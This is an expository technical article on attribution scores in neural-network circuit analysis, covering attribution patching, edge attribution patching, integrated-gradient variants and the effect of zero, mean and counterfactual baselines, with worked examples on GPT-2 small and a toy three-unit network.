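# Attribution scores in circuit analysis and weight saliency: how each ranks the components of a neural network

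## What is being scored, and what does a score claim?

Circuit analysis explains what a trained neural network does by finding the parts that do it. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines by its focus on a network's internal mechanisms and their relation to its behaviour. A researcher picks one narrow behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence, and looks for the circuit, which is the small set of parts that carries it out.

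A neural network has a great many parts, and most of them matter little for any one behaviour. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) counts about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small, a language model that is tiny by present standards. Researchers therefore need a score, one number per part, to rank them. The usual fast score, attribution patching, multiplies a change in a part's activation by a gradient. Research on pruning, which shrinks a network by deleting weights, has long used a similar product called weight saliency, a weight times a gradient. Whether the two scores measure the same thing depends on what goes into each product and on what a researcher means by saying that a part "matters".

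### Components that add to a shared stream

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers. The vector then goes through 12 layers, each of which adds something to it. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and later layers take their input from it.

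Two kinds of parts write to the stream, attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An attention head moves information between positions in the text by reading from the stream at one token and adding a result at another. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer. An MLP follows the heads in each layer and works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, and Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, write each neuron's contribution as a single number times a fixed vector. The heads in a layer can be separated too. Elhage and colleagues show that having each head add its own output independently is mathematically equivalent to the original description of the transformer, which treats the heads as one block.

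A researcher can therefore replace one head's output without changing what the other components have already added to the sum. Later layers take the altered sum as input and compute something different from it, so the components' effects on the final answer are not necessarily additive, even though their outputs are.

A component is any part of the network that receives a score: a head, a neuron, an MLP layer, a group of weights or an edge. An edge carries one component's output to a later component's input. Because every layer reads from and writes to the same residual stream, an edge can run directly from a head in the first layer to a head in the tenth.

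A component applies the same weights, which are multipliers fixed by training, to every input. Its activations are the values it produces on a particular input, so they change from sentence to sentence.

To score either kind, a researcher needs a number to explain. At the last position, the network converts the residual stream into a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means that token is more likely to come next. The researcher computes the number to explain, called the metric M, from the output, often from two of these logits. The gradient of M with respect to an activation or a weight is the rate at which M changes when that quantity changes slightly and the others at the same stage stay fixed. One backward pass through the network computes all of these gradients. Training uses only the gradients with respect to weights. In *Attribution Patching*, the post that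 introduced the method, Nanda notes that it is unusual to take gradients with respect to activations.

### Mary, John and the drink

The standard test case in this literature is indirect object identification. The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end in "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose the task because a simple rule solves it: output the name that is not the subject of the last clause. Their main metric is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small's logit difference averages 3.56, and the correct name has the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

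The average probability of the correct name is only 49%, so the model gives much of the probability to other words, which the logit difference ignores. The logit difference also cancels the effect of any component that raises both names' logits equally, such as one that detects that a name should come next. It still includes any fixed bias toward one name. Nanda found that such a bias favours "John" over "Mary" by about 1, against a total difference of about 3, and removed it by averaging over pairs of sentences with the names exchanged.

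A component's contribution can be measured only against an alternative, so researchers pair the clean input, which produces the behaviour, with a corrupted one. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) replace the second "John" with "Mary" to give "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John", so M, which is still "Mary" minus "John", should turn negative. The two sentences are identical before the changed word, so all their activations there are identical too.

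The choice of corrupted input determines which components a comparison can find. Suppose the researcher also reverses the names at the start: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The answer is again "John", but it now comes first, where "Mary" was in the clean sentence. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that such a pair traces the indirect object's identity but not its position. That omission matters here because Wang and colleagues found that the circuit relies more on position than on the names themselves. Their own corrupted sentences use three unrelated names, so no answer is correct. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) hold in *MIB*, a benchmark that still includes this task, that the corrupted input largely defines the task.

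Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice. Others, the S-Inhibition Heads, use that information to turn attention away from "John". Three Name Mover Heads then copy the remaining name to the output. Two Negative Name Mover Heads lower the logit of the correct name.

### A network small enough to check by hand

GPT-2 small is too large to trace a score through by hand, so this example uses a much smaller network. It takes two numbers, x = (x₁, x₂), and feeds them to three units, A, B and C. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, with no constant term (bias), and then applies a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The metric is M = 2A − B + C. The clean input is (2, 1) and the corrupted input is (1, 1).

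| Unit | Incoming weights | Factor in M | Clean activation | Corrupted activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| B | (−1, 3) | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | (0, 4) | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| **M** | | | **9** | **6** |

For B on the clean input, the sum is −1 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 1. The clean metric is 2 × 3 − 1 + 4 = 9, and the corrupted metric is 2 × 2 − 2 + 4 = 6.

The units have rough counterparts in the language model. A resembles a Name Mover Head because it is more active on the clean input and pushes M up. B pushes M down, as the Negative Name Mover Heads do. C gives 4 on both inputs because its weight from x₁ is zero and only x₁ changes between them.

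If A's activation rises by 0.1, M rises by 0.2, so the gradient of M with respect to A's activation is 2. M also has a gradient with respect to each weight. If A's first incoming weight rises by 0.1 on the clean input, A rises by 0.2 because x₁ is 2. M then rises by 0.4, so its gradient with respect to that weight is 4.

### Three claims a score can make

Suppose that head 9 in layer 9, one of the Name Mover Heads, ranks near the top. A reader could take this to mean that the head's signal differs between the two inputs, that the behaviour breaks without the head, or that the head's weights store the ability, and each of these claims needs separate evidence.

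**The signal differs.** The most modest reading of a score is that the head's output differs between the two inputs and M responds to the difference. Activation patching tests this directly. The researcher copies the head's activation from one run into the other, runs the rest of the model, and measures the change in M. Units A and B can pass this test, but C cannot, however much it adds to M. Heimersheim and Nanda give an equivalent example in language. Patching between a prompt about the country Angela Merkel leads and a prompt about the country Joe Biden leads will find components that deal with the particular person, but will miss those that register only that the answer is a country.

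**The behaviour breaks without it.** C shows that a component can be needed without carrying any difference between the inputs, because removing C would lower M on both. A component can also carry a difference and do little damage when removed. The output of the Name Mover Heads depends on which name is correct, but when Wang and colleagues knocked out all three, the logit difference dropped by only 5%. Other heads that had not been doing this job took over the copying. A researcher who measured only this drop would have concluded that the Name Mover Heads hardly mattered.

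Guo, Du and Chen (2026) measured this gap in *Beyond Importance*. They split GPT-2 small into 24 blocks, one attention block and one MLP per layer, and intervened on each block at the last token in two ways: they replaced its activation with one from another prompt, or they set it to zero. On factual questions, the squared change in M for the first MLP was 2.3 times as large under the swap as under deletion. When the prompt was "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" and the swapped-in activation came from a prompt about the Cologne Carnival, the correct answer, "Yahoo", fell from first place to 95th. Three standard importance scores rank this MLP 9th, 11th and 13th of the 24 blocks, while their own method ranks it first. Their ranking depends on the contrast between swapping and deleting, which is a different quantity from overall importance, so the disagreement does not make the standard scores wrong.

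Even if activations are only ever swapped, the direction of copying matters. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run shows what breaks the behaviour, while copying clean activations into the corrupted run shows what restores it. In the two simplest cases Heimersheim and Nanda work through, corrupting one of two components breaks nothing if either is enough on its own, and restoring one restores nothing if both are needed. So neither sufficiency nor necessity implies the other. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticises the common inference that a set of components is the mechanism because changing it changes the behaviour, since other pathways might work equally well.

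**The weights store the ability.** This is the strongest of the claims, and it matters to anyone who wants to edit or prune a model. Sun and colleagues object that a component can look critical in its activations when it only gathers or amplifies signals from earlier components. Head 9 in layer 9 is a mixed case. Its weights do contain an ability to copy names. Wang and colleagues checked the weights directly and found that each Name Mover Head reproduced the input name among its top five tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. But the head copies "Mary" and not "John" because earlier heads, whose weights detect the repeated name, have steered its attention.

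*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examined Causal Tracing, a form of activation patching that researchers had used to locate facts in a model, and found that it does not indicate which layer's weights to edit in order to change those facts. The paper's explanation is that where a fact is stored and which layer to edit are different questions. If edits can succeed in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored, then a successful edit is also weak evidence of where the fact was stored.

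Scoring weights instead of activations doesn't settle the matter either. The gradient for A's first weight was 2 × 2 = 4, because M multiplies A by 2 and x₁ was 2. Neither factor comes from A's incoming weights.

### Which way the sign points

Papers use different sign conventions, so a reader who moves between them can easily mistake a helpful component for a harmful one. In the rest of this report, an attribution score is the predicted change in M when a baseline value replaces the clean activation. The baseline can be zero, an average, or the activation from the corrupted input.

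attribution score = (baseline value − clean activation) × gradient of M at the clean input

If a component's activation is a vector, its score is the sum of the products over the vector's entries. A component that supports the behaviour gets a negative score, because M should fall when its clean activation is removed. A positive score means that the component was lowering M.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the estimate as the gradient times a change δ, which matches this convention when δ is the baseline minus the clean activation. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, also use the corrupted activation minus the clean one, but they rank by absolute value, so helpful and harmful components with scores of similar size rank near each other.

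Nanda instead multiplies the clean activation minus the corrupted one by the gradient on the corrupted run. The product predicts how far M recovers when a clean activation is put into the corrupted run, so helpful components get positive scores. Reversing its sign does not in general give the score defined above, because the gradient is taken on a different input, but it does in the small network, where M is a plain weighted sum of the three activations. Mueller and colleagues define the logit difference as the logit of the corrupted input's answer minus that of the clean input's answer, which flips the sign of every score even if the formula stays the same. The sign is also easy to misread in weight saliency, where weight times gradient is the negative of the predicted change in M when the weight is set to zero.

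## How does attribution patching score every component at once?

Attribution patching estimates what activation patching measures exactly: the change in M when a component's corrupted activation replaces its clean one.

The exact method takes a lot of computation because each component needs its own run. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) counts N interventions per prompt for N components, so doubling either the components or the prompts doubles the work. That is manageable for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but there are far more components at smaller scales. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) treat each neuron at each token as a separate component, and count 2.7 billion of them for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a large language model from 2022.

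### A straight line in place of a new run

Take one component and keep the clean input fixed. Let a be the component's clean activation and b the baseline value, which here is its activation on the corrupted input. Let f(v) be the value of M when the researcher sets the activation to v and recomputes the rest of the model. Then f(a) is the ordinary clean metric, and f(b) − f(a) is the exact effect of the patch. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces f with the straight line that has the same value and slope at a:

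f(b) ≈ f(a) + (b − a) · ∇f(a)

Moving f(a) to the left gives the attribution score:

f(b) − f(a) ≈ (b − a) · ∇f(a)

The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and summing the products. The expansion leaves out terms in the square and higher powers of b − a, so the estimate is good when the patch is small or when f is nearly linear between a and b. Pruning research used the same expansion earlier, and Kramár and colleagues credit it to two pruning papers from 2016 and 2017, as well as to Nanda.

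Three passes through the model supply a, b and the gradient for every component:

1. Run the corrupted input and store every activation. These are the values of b.
2. Run the clean input, store every activation and compute M. These are the values of a.
3. Run a backward pass from M through the clean run and store the gradient at every activation.

A single backward pass is enough because it starts at the output and computes each layer's gradient from the gradient of the layer after it. By the time it reaches the first layer, it has computed the gradient at every activation in between, so the researcher only has to save these gradients. Each score then takes one subtraction, one multiplication and one sum.

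Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is about four forward passes regardless of the number of components. GPT-2 XL, a larger model in the same family, has 1,200 heads. On a prompt of 100 tokens, patching each head at each position would take 120,000 forward passes, or 30,000 times as many. Nanda concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since a researcher could first patch each head at all positions together, then patch only the heads that matter position by position.

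The gradient at an early activation covers every route by which that activation affects M, including routes through later components. Scores from different layers therefore don't add up, because part of the effect of a head in layer 7 may pass through a head in layer 8 and would be counted twice. Scores within one layer do add up, so an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores.

In the small network from the previous section, where M = 2A − B + C, the scores are as follows.

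| Unit | Clean activation | Corrupted activation | Gradient of M | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | **−3** |

The metric falls from 9 on the clean input to 6 on the corrupted one, which matches the total of −3 exactly. The expansion has no error here because M is a weighted sum of the three activations, so f is a straight line. The units are also all in one layer, so the total counts no effect twice.

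B's score is negative, which is normally the sign of a helpful component, even though B lowers M. This happens because B is more active on the corrupted input, so copying in its corrupted activation lowers M further. The score depends on the difference between B's two activations, so a different baseline could reverse its sign.

### Which run supplies the gradient

The linear approximation starts from the model's state before the patch, so the gradient must come from the run that receives the patch. Nanda patches into the corrupted run, so he takes the gradient from that run. Reversing the direction of the patch only changes the sign of the activation difference, but it can change the gradient completely.

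For example, suppose the small network counts A only up to 2.5, so that M = 2 × min(A, 2.5) − B + C. The clean metric is now 8 and the corrupted metric is still 6. Copying A's corrupted activation into the clean run lowers M from 8 to 7. But A = 3 is above the cap, so a slight change in A doesn't affect M, and both the gradient and the score are zero. In the other direction, the gradient in the corrupted run, where A = 2, is 2, so the predicted recovery is (3 − 2) × 2 = 2. But copying A's clean activation into the corrupted run raises M by only 1, from 6 to 7.

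So the same unit's score is zero in one direction and twice its true effect in the other. Transformers have similar flat regions. For example, an attention weight lies between 0 and 1, and near either end it barely changes when its inputs change slightly.

### From components to edges

A head's score does not show which later components use its output. To find out, Syed and colleagues apply the same estimate to edges, a method they call edge attribution patching (EAP). The exact intervention on an edge from component u to component v changes u's output only in v's input. Every other component still receives u's clean output.

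Nanda, who described the idea in the original post, suggests picturing a private copy of the residual stream just before v, which v alone reads. The gradient of M with respect to that copy measures only what reaches M through v. The score is then

edge score (u → v) = (u's corrupted output − u's clean output) · gradient of M at v's input

One factor comes from u's output and the other from v's input. We can multiply them because components add their outputs to the stream, so a change in u's output changes v's input by the same amount. However, the model rescales the stream before each component reads it, and Nanda treats the scaling factor as a constant.

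In the small network, edge scores add up to component scores. Only x₁ differs between the two inputs, and it falls by 1. In the original version, without the cap, M's gradient with respect to x₁ is 2 through A, 1 through B and 0 through C. The three edges from x₁ therefore score −2, −1 and 0, which add up to x₁'s score of −3. The edges into A score −2 (from x₁) and 0 (from x₂), which add up to A's score of −2. Nanda expects the edges into a transformer component to add up in the same way when the sum includes the edge from the token embeddings, the vectors that start off the stream.

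Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. Most of them lead into heads, because a head has three separate inputs: the query and the key, which determine where it attends, and the value, which determines what it copies. Every component in an earlier layer can feed each of the three. In total, 31,320 edges lead into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the final logits.

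Exact patching would need 32,491 runs for every pair of prompts. EAP needs the same three passes as before, which take about 8,000 times less compute, going by Nanda's estimate for the passes and leaving out the multiplications. The saving grows with the model, since the number of edges rises roughly with the square of the number of components. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) counts more than 79,000 edges in Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. Exact patching of every edge took too much compute for Syed and colleagues even on GPT-2 small, so they ran it only on a smaller model.

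Edge scores can recover details that Wang and colleagues had to work out by hand. On the sentences about Mary and John, Nanda looked at the edges around one S-Inhibition Head. The heads that detect the repeated name affected this head mainly through its value input, and it affected the Name Mover Heads through their queries, which matches the manual account.

### Averaging the gradient between the two inputs

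In the capped network, A received a score of zero although it mattered. Some metrics give every component a score of zero, whether or not it matters. One is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output probabilities are from the unpatched model's. Researchers like it because it works for any task. But before any patch the divergence is zero, its minimum, so its gradient is zero everywhere in the network. Syed and colleagues avoided the problem by using metrics specific to each task, such as the logit difference.

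Hanna and colleagues instead take gradients at several points between the corrupted and the clean input. They adapted the idea from integrated gradients, a 2017 method for scoring a model's inputs, and call the result EAP-IG. It works as follows:

1. Run both inputs and store each component's output, as in EAP.
2. Blend the token embeddings of the two inputs in m equal steps, from mostly corrupted to fully clean. The blends correspond to no real text, but the model can still process them.
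3. Run the model forward and backward on each blend, and store the gradient at every component's input.
4. Average the m gradients and multiply the average by the difference in u's output from step 1.

If e and e′ are the clean and corrupted embeddings, and z and z′ are u's clean and corrupted outputs, the score is

EAP-IG score (u → v) = (z′ − z) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥM(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)), with k running from 1 to m

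∇ᵥM is the gradient of M at v's input. Hanna and colleagues write the formula with a loss equal to −M, which reverses the sign. The last blend, k = m, is the clean input. When m = 1, this is the only blend, so the method reduces to EAP.

In the capped network, five steps give A the values 2.2, 2.4, 2.6, 2.8 and 3. The gradient of M with respect to A is 2 at the first two values and 0 at the other three, so the average is 0.8. A's score becomes (2 − 3) × 0.8 = −0.8, which is closer to the exact effect of −1 than EAP's score of 0.

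Hanna and colleagues also chose five steps, which makes EAP-IG about five times as slow as EAP. They tried up to 50 steps on three tasks with GPT-2 small, and all step counts above two gave similarly faithful circuits. The original integrated gradients method usually needs between 20 and 300 steps. One explanation they offer for the difference is that a clean and a corrupted sentence are closer together than a photograph and the black image often used as its baseline.

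The intermediate blends may not be necessary. Hanna and colleagues tried averaging just the gradients from the clean and corrupted inputs, and EAP-IG did better than this simpler method on only one of six tasks. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from using at least one gradient taken somewhere other than the clean input.

EAP-IG would not become exact patching even with more steps. An exact patch changes one component while the model otherwise runs on the clean input, whereas EAP-IG's blended inputs shift all the components together. Its average gradient is therefore computed with every component partly corrupted. Consistent with this, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's estimates were not consistently closer to the exact effects than EAP's, even where its circuits were more faithful.

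### Adding up positions, prompts and signs

These formulas produce a score for each component at each token of each prompt pair. To rank the components, a researcher has to combine these scores into one number per component, and the method of combining them can change the ranking considerably.

A patch replaces all 768 entries of a single vector together, so their products should be added with their signs kept.

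It is less obvious how to combine scores across token positions. A signed sum estimates the effect of patching a component at every token at once. If an edge scores −3 at one token and +3 at another, the sum is zero and the edge drops out of the ranking, although it matters at both tokens. Sums also favour edges with small effects at many tokens. An edge that scores −0.5 at each of 20 tokens totals −10 and outranks an edge that scores −8 at the one token where the model computes its answer.

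Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured both problems on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. They ranked the edges by EAP score in two ways, taking absolute values either before or after summing over positions. Of the top 1% of edges, 17.1% differed between the two rankings. As a control, they applied the same method to different subsets of the data, and only 3.9% differed, so chance explains little of the gap. Replacing the sum of absolute scores with the largest absolute score at any position changed 17.5% of the top 1%, compared with 3.6% for the control.

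Haklay and colleagues address this by scoring every position separately. This requires edges that run between positions, which the EAP formula does not cover. To score these edges, they swap a single query, key or value vector, recompute the head's output, and multiply the change in that output by the gradient there. The positions must also correspond across prompts. When prompts differ in length, they label stretches of text by role, such as "Subject", and add up the scores within each stretch.

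Averaging over prompts raises the same question of when to take the absolute value. Kramár and colleagues define a component's true contribution as the absolute value of its average effect, so opposite effects on different prompts cancel. But when they estimate it, they average the absolute scores, as do Syed and colleagues. This prevents cancellation when a component helps on some prompts and hurts on others. It also inflates noisy scores, since scores that scatter randomly around zero have a positive average once the signs are removed. Neither order helps much with a component that responds only to one name, because its effect is large on a few prompts and absent on the rest.

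The sign of an edge's score can change with the sample of data used. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, computed EAP-IG scores on ten samples of the same data. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, 9.1% of the edges had positive scores in some samples and negative scores in others. To filter out such edges, they suggest computing a confidence interval for each edge's score and keeping the edge only if the whole interval lies beyond a threshold.

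Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, select the top 10% of components for each prompt, without averaging scores, and keep those selected for at least half of the prompts. Across five models and six tasks, the kept components made up a median of 88.6% of a single prompt's selection when the components were heads and MLP layers, and 3.9% when they were individual neurons. A combined ranking of neurons can therefore poorly describe what happens on any one prompt. The high figure for heads and MLP layers is less reassuring than it looks, because much the same MLP layers rank near the top on every task.

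After averaging, the researcher chooses whether to rank edges by signed or absolute score. Ranking by signed score, with the most helpful edges first, gives a circuit that performs the task well, but it leaves out components such as the Negative Name Mover Heads, which are part of how the model behaves even though they lower M. Hanna and colleagues therefore rank by absolute score. The MIB benchmark uses signed scores to test how well a circuit performs and absolute scores to test how closely it matches the full model.

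Nikankin and colleagues found that ranking edges by absolute score can include too many harmful edges even for the second purpose. They reserve a share of the circuit for the most helpful edges and fill the rest by absolute score. The best share varies by task, so the researcher has to tune it.

The top edges in a ranking may not connect to one another, and an edge with no path to the logits can't affect the circuit's output. Hanna and colleagues therefore build the circuit backwards from the logits. At each step they add the edge with the largest absolute score among those that lead into a component already in the circuit.

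### Components against edges on a new behaviour

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, compared component and edge scores on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards itself. They turned 100 numerical questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options. They put a low or high number before each question, in a sentence about a slot machine. The matched control prompt replaced the number with a string of X's of the same token length. The metric was the logit of the correct option minus that of the option that matched the irrelevant number.

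The control prompt served as the clean input and the anchored prompt as the corrupted one. The researchers scored the components or edges of two Qwen and two Llama models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They then kept the top-ranked ones at their control values and set the rest to their anchored values. They measured faithfulness as the share of the metric's gap between the two prompts that this recovered. They repeated the test for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the components or edges, and summarised the results as the area under the curve, where 1 is the maximum.

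| What receives a score | Gradient | Lowest of 8 results | Highest of 8 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | Clean input only | 0.361 | 0.671 |
| Components | Average over blends | 0.602 | 0.714 |
| Edges | Clean input only (EAP) | 0.840 | 0.958 |
| Edges | Average over blends (EAP-IG) | 0.915 | 0.971 |

Each method has eight results, one for each combination of model and number range (low or high). The worst edge result is better than the best component result. Averaging the gradient improved the edge results in every case except the base Llama model with low numbers. It improved the component results in six of the eight cases, sometimes by a large amount. For the base Qwen model with low numbers, the result rose from 0.361 to 0.705.

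Edges may have the advantage because they are smaller units, rather than because their scores estimate exact patching more accurately. Owusu and colleagues did not measure how accurate the scores were. A circuit made of components must keep or drop everything a head sends out, while a circuit made of edges can keep only the connection that matters. A small fraction of the edges can therefore recover more of the behaviour than the same fraction of the components, even if both sets of scores are equally good. The comparison between the two kinds of gradient doesn't have this problem, because the units stay the same and only the score changes.

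## What do zero, mean and counterfactual baselines make a score mean?

In the examples so far, the baseline value in an attribution score came from the corrupted input. Using zero or an average activation instead can change the ranking.

### The same gradient with a different baseline

Let a be the clean activation and g the gradient of M with respect to it. The gradient comes from the clean run, so it does not depend on the baseline. Scores against two baselines b₁ and b₂ therefore differ by

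(b₁ − a) · g − (b₂ − a) · g = (b₁ − b₂) · g

The difference between a component's scores under two baselines depends only on how far apart the baselines are and how M responds, because the clean activation cancels. If a component has a large output that is identical on the clean and corrupted inputs, its score against the corrupted input is zero, but its score against the zero baseline is −a · g, which can be the largest in the network.

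Unit C in the small network is such a component. The table gives the scores of all three units on the clean input (2, 1), where A, B and C have activations of 3, 1 and 4 and gradients of 2, −1 and 1. The last column uses each unit's average activation over the four inputs (2, 1), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (1, 0). These averages are 2 for A, 0.75 for B and 2 for C.

| Unit | Score against zero | Score against the corrupted input | Score against the average of four inputs |
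|---|---|---|---|
| A | −6 | −2 | −2 |
| B | +1 | −1 | +0.25 |
| C | −4 | 0 | −2 |

Ranked by absolute score, C is second under the zero baseline, last under the corrupted-input baseline and tied with A under the mean baseline. B's score changes sign because setting B to zero removes the 1 that it subtracts from M.

M is a weighted sum of the activations, so every number in the table is the exact effect of the replacement. Deleting C would lower M by 4, while swapping its activation between the two inputs would not change M. The columns differ because each shows the effect of a different intervention, so a more accurate estimate would not remove the difference.

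### What each baseline leaves in place

A score against a zero baseline reflects the component's entire output on an input, including any part that is the same on every input. A score against the mean reflects only the difference between that output and the component's average output over a dataset. A counterfactual baseline, such as the activation on a corrupted prompt, narrows the score further to the difference between the component's outputs on two particular prompts.

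*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains the choice between zero and mean ablation using a task in which the model must pick between the names Mary and John. Researchers should use mean ablation if they take it for granted that a name comes next and want to know how the model picks the right one. If they also want the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, they should use zero ablation. They then need a metric other than the logit difference, such as the probability of the correct name, because the logit difference cancels anything that raises both names' logits equally.

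Miller and colleagues also tested a case where they knew the right answer in advance, using Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. At each position, one Tracr model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are x's. The only information the model uses from the edge between its input and its second-layer attention head is each token's position. Positions are the same for every input, so replacing the edge's activation with one from another input preserves this information, while replacing it with zero destroys it.

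Conmy and colleagues counted this edge as part of the correct circuit, which is right under zero ablation, but they tested search methods that swap activations between inputs. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit for swaps and applied every method to edges. All three methods then recovered this circuit perfectly. Whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out positions is part of the task, which can't be determined from the set of prompts.

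A mean baseline preserves whatever is constant across the dataset, so the score depends on which inputs the dataset contains. If the small network's average covers only the clean and corrupted inputs, C's average is 4 and its score is 0. Adding two inputs with a different x₂ lowers the average to 2 and the score to −2. The average can also retain information that it should remove. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that if only one prompt in the dataset is long enough to reach a certain position, the average there is that prompt's own activation. They pool the late positions to avoid this.

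Mean-baseline scores can also cancel when averaged over prompts. If the gradient is the same on every input, as it is in the small network, a component's signed scores average to exactly zero over the dataset that supplied the mean. In that network, A's scores on the four inputs are −2, 0, 0 and +2. On a language task, the metric usually depends on each prompt's correct answer, so the gradient changes with the prompt and the scores cancel only partially. Even partial cancellation is a reason to look at the scores on individual prompts before averaging them.

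A counterfactual baseline needs a second prompt whose tokens line up with those of the first, position by position. In Li and Janson's example, "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of", the word "not" shifts every later token by one place, so a swap at the position of "city" brings in an activation computed at "a". The resulting score includes the effect of the misalignment as well as the effect of the negation. Aligned pairs are hard to find for many behaviours, such as following directions whose order matters.

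The researcher makes the corrupted prompt by changing a few words of the clean one, so it also depends on the clean prompt and can pass on useful information, such as the length and structure of the sentence. Li and Janson reserve the term "total ablation" for replacements that do not depend on the input. Zero, the mean and the activation on a randomly drawn input qualify, but a matched counterfactual does not.

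### Averaging the activations or averaging the effects

Resample ablation with random inputs looks quite different from mean ablation. In one, the later layers receive activations that really occurred, and in the other they receive a blend that may never occur. For a first-order score the difference disappears. If b is the activation on a randomly drawn input and μ is its average, then

average of (b − a) · g = (μ − a) · g

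because a and g stay fixed while b varies. The average resample score is exactly the mean score, so a researcher can compute μ once and skip the resampling. This holds only for signed scores. Absolute resample scores have an average at least as large as the absolute mean score, and usually larger.

The exact effects of mean and resample ablation do differ, because the model's response is usually nonlinear. In the capped network from before, A counts only up to 2.5 and the metric M is 8 on the clean input. If the dataset consists of the clean and corrupted inputs, where A is 3 and 2 respectively, mean ablation sets A to 2.5 and M stays at 8. Resample ablation sets A to 3 half the time and to 2 the other half, so M is 8 or 7 and averages 7.5. Both first-order scores are zero, because the gradient at A = 3 is zero.

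If f(v) is the value of M when the activation is v, the gap between the two exact effects is roughly half the second derivative of f at μ times the variance of b. The gap is large for components whose activations vary a lot and for which f is strongly curved near μ. Miller and colleagues found a gap of this kind on indirect object identification. When they ablated everything outside Wang and colleagues' circuit, resample ablation preserved systematically less of the logit difference than mean ablation. The gap was statistically significant when they ablated whole components but not edges.

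Causal Tracing, the method for locating facts, instead adds random Gaussian noise to the subject's token embeddings and lets it spread through the model. The noisy embedding is still centred on the clean one, so this is only a partial ablation in Li and Janson's terms. Zero-mean noise added directly to a component's own activation would be useless for a first-order score, because the score would also average zero. Noise in the embeddings works better because the later layers turn it into a shift in the average activation.

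### Is zero a meaningful value?

Wang and colleagues chose mean ablation partly because zero is an arbitrary point. Suppose we change the small network so that C outputs 10 more and the metric subtracts 10 to compensate. M stays the same on every input. C's score against zero goes from −4 to −14, but its scores against the corrupted input and the average don't change, because the extra 10 is in both those baselines and the clean activation.

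The same rewriting is possible in GPT-2. Each attention head adds a fixed bias to the values it copies. Because the head's attention weights sum to one, this bias adds the same vector to its output at every position. Moving that vector into the bias shared by all the heads in the layer would leave the model's behavior unchanged, but it would change the head's score against a zero baseline. The score therefore depends partly on where training happened to put a constant.

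A second objection is that zeroing a component can disrupt later layers, which learned to work with a residual stream that contains every component's usual output. Deleting a large constant can move the stream to values it never takes in normal use. Senthil Kumar (2026) avoids zero in *Circuit Condensation* because a drop in performance could mean that the connection mattered or merely that the later layers received unfamiliar input. Even Li and Janson exempt the padding token at the start of each prompt from their zero ablation. They treat it as part of the architecture because its activations are the same for every prompt and heads may attend to it when no other token is relevant.

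An attribution score against zero does not include this kind of damage, because it extrapolates linearly from the clean run without running the model with the component set to zero. The exact effect that the score is meant to predict does include it. The step from a to zero is also often longer than the step to another prompt's activation, so the linear estimate can have a larger error.

Zero also has advantages. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so setting a component's output to zero is equivalent to removing it. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) uses this to remove components from GPT-2 small permanently. By its formulas, deleting one head removes about 197,000 weights and deleting one MLP removes about 4.7 million. Mean ablation also permits deletion, as long as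 a constant vector replaces the component. A counterfactual baseline does not, because the model would need a second prompt every time it ran. Zero also connects these scores to pruning, where deleting a weight means setting it to zero.

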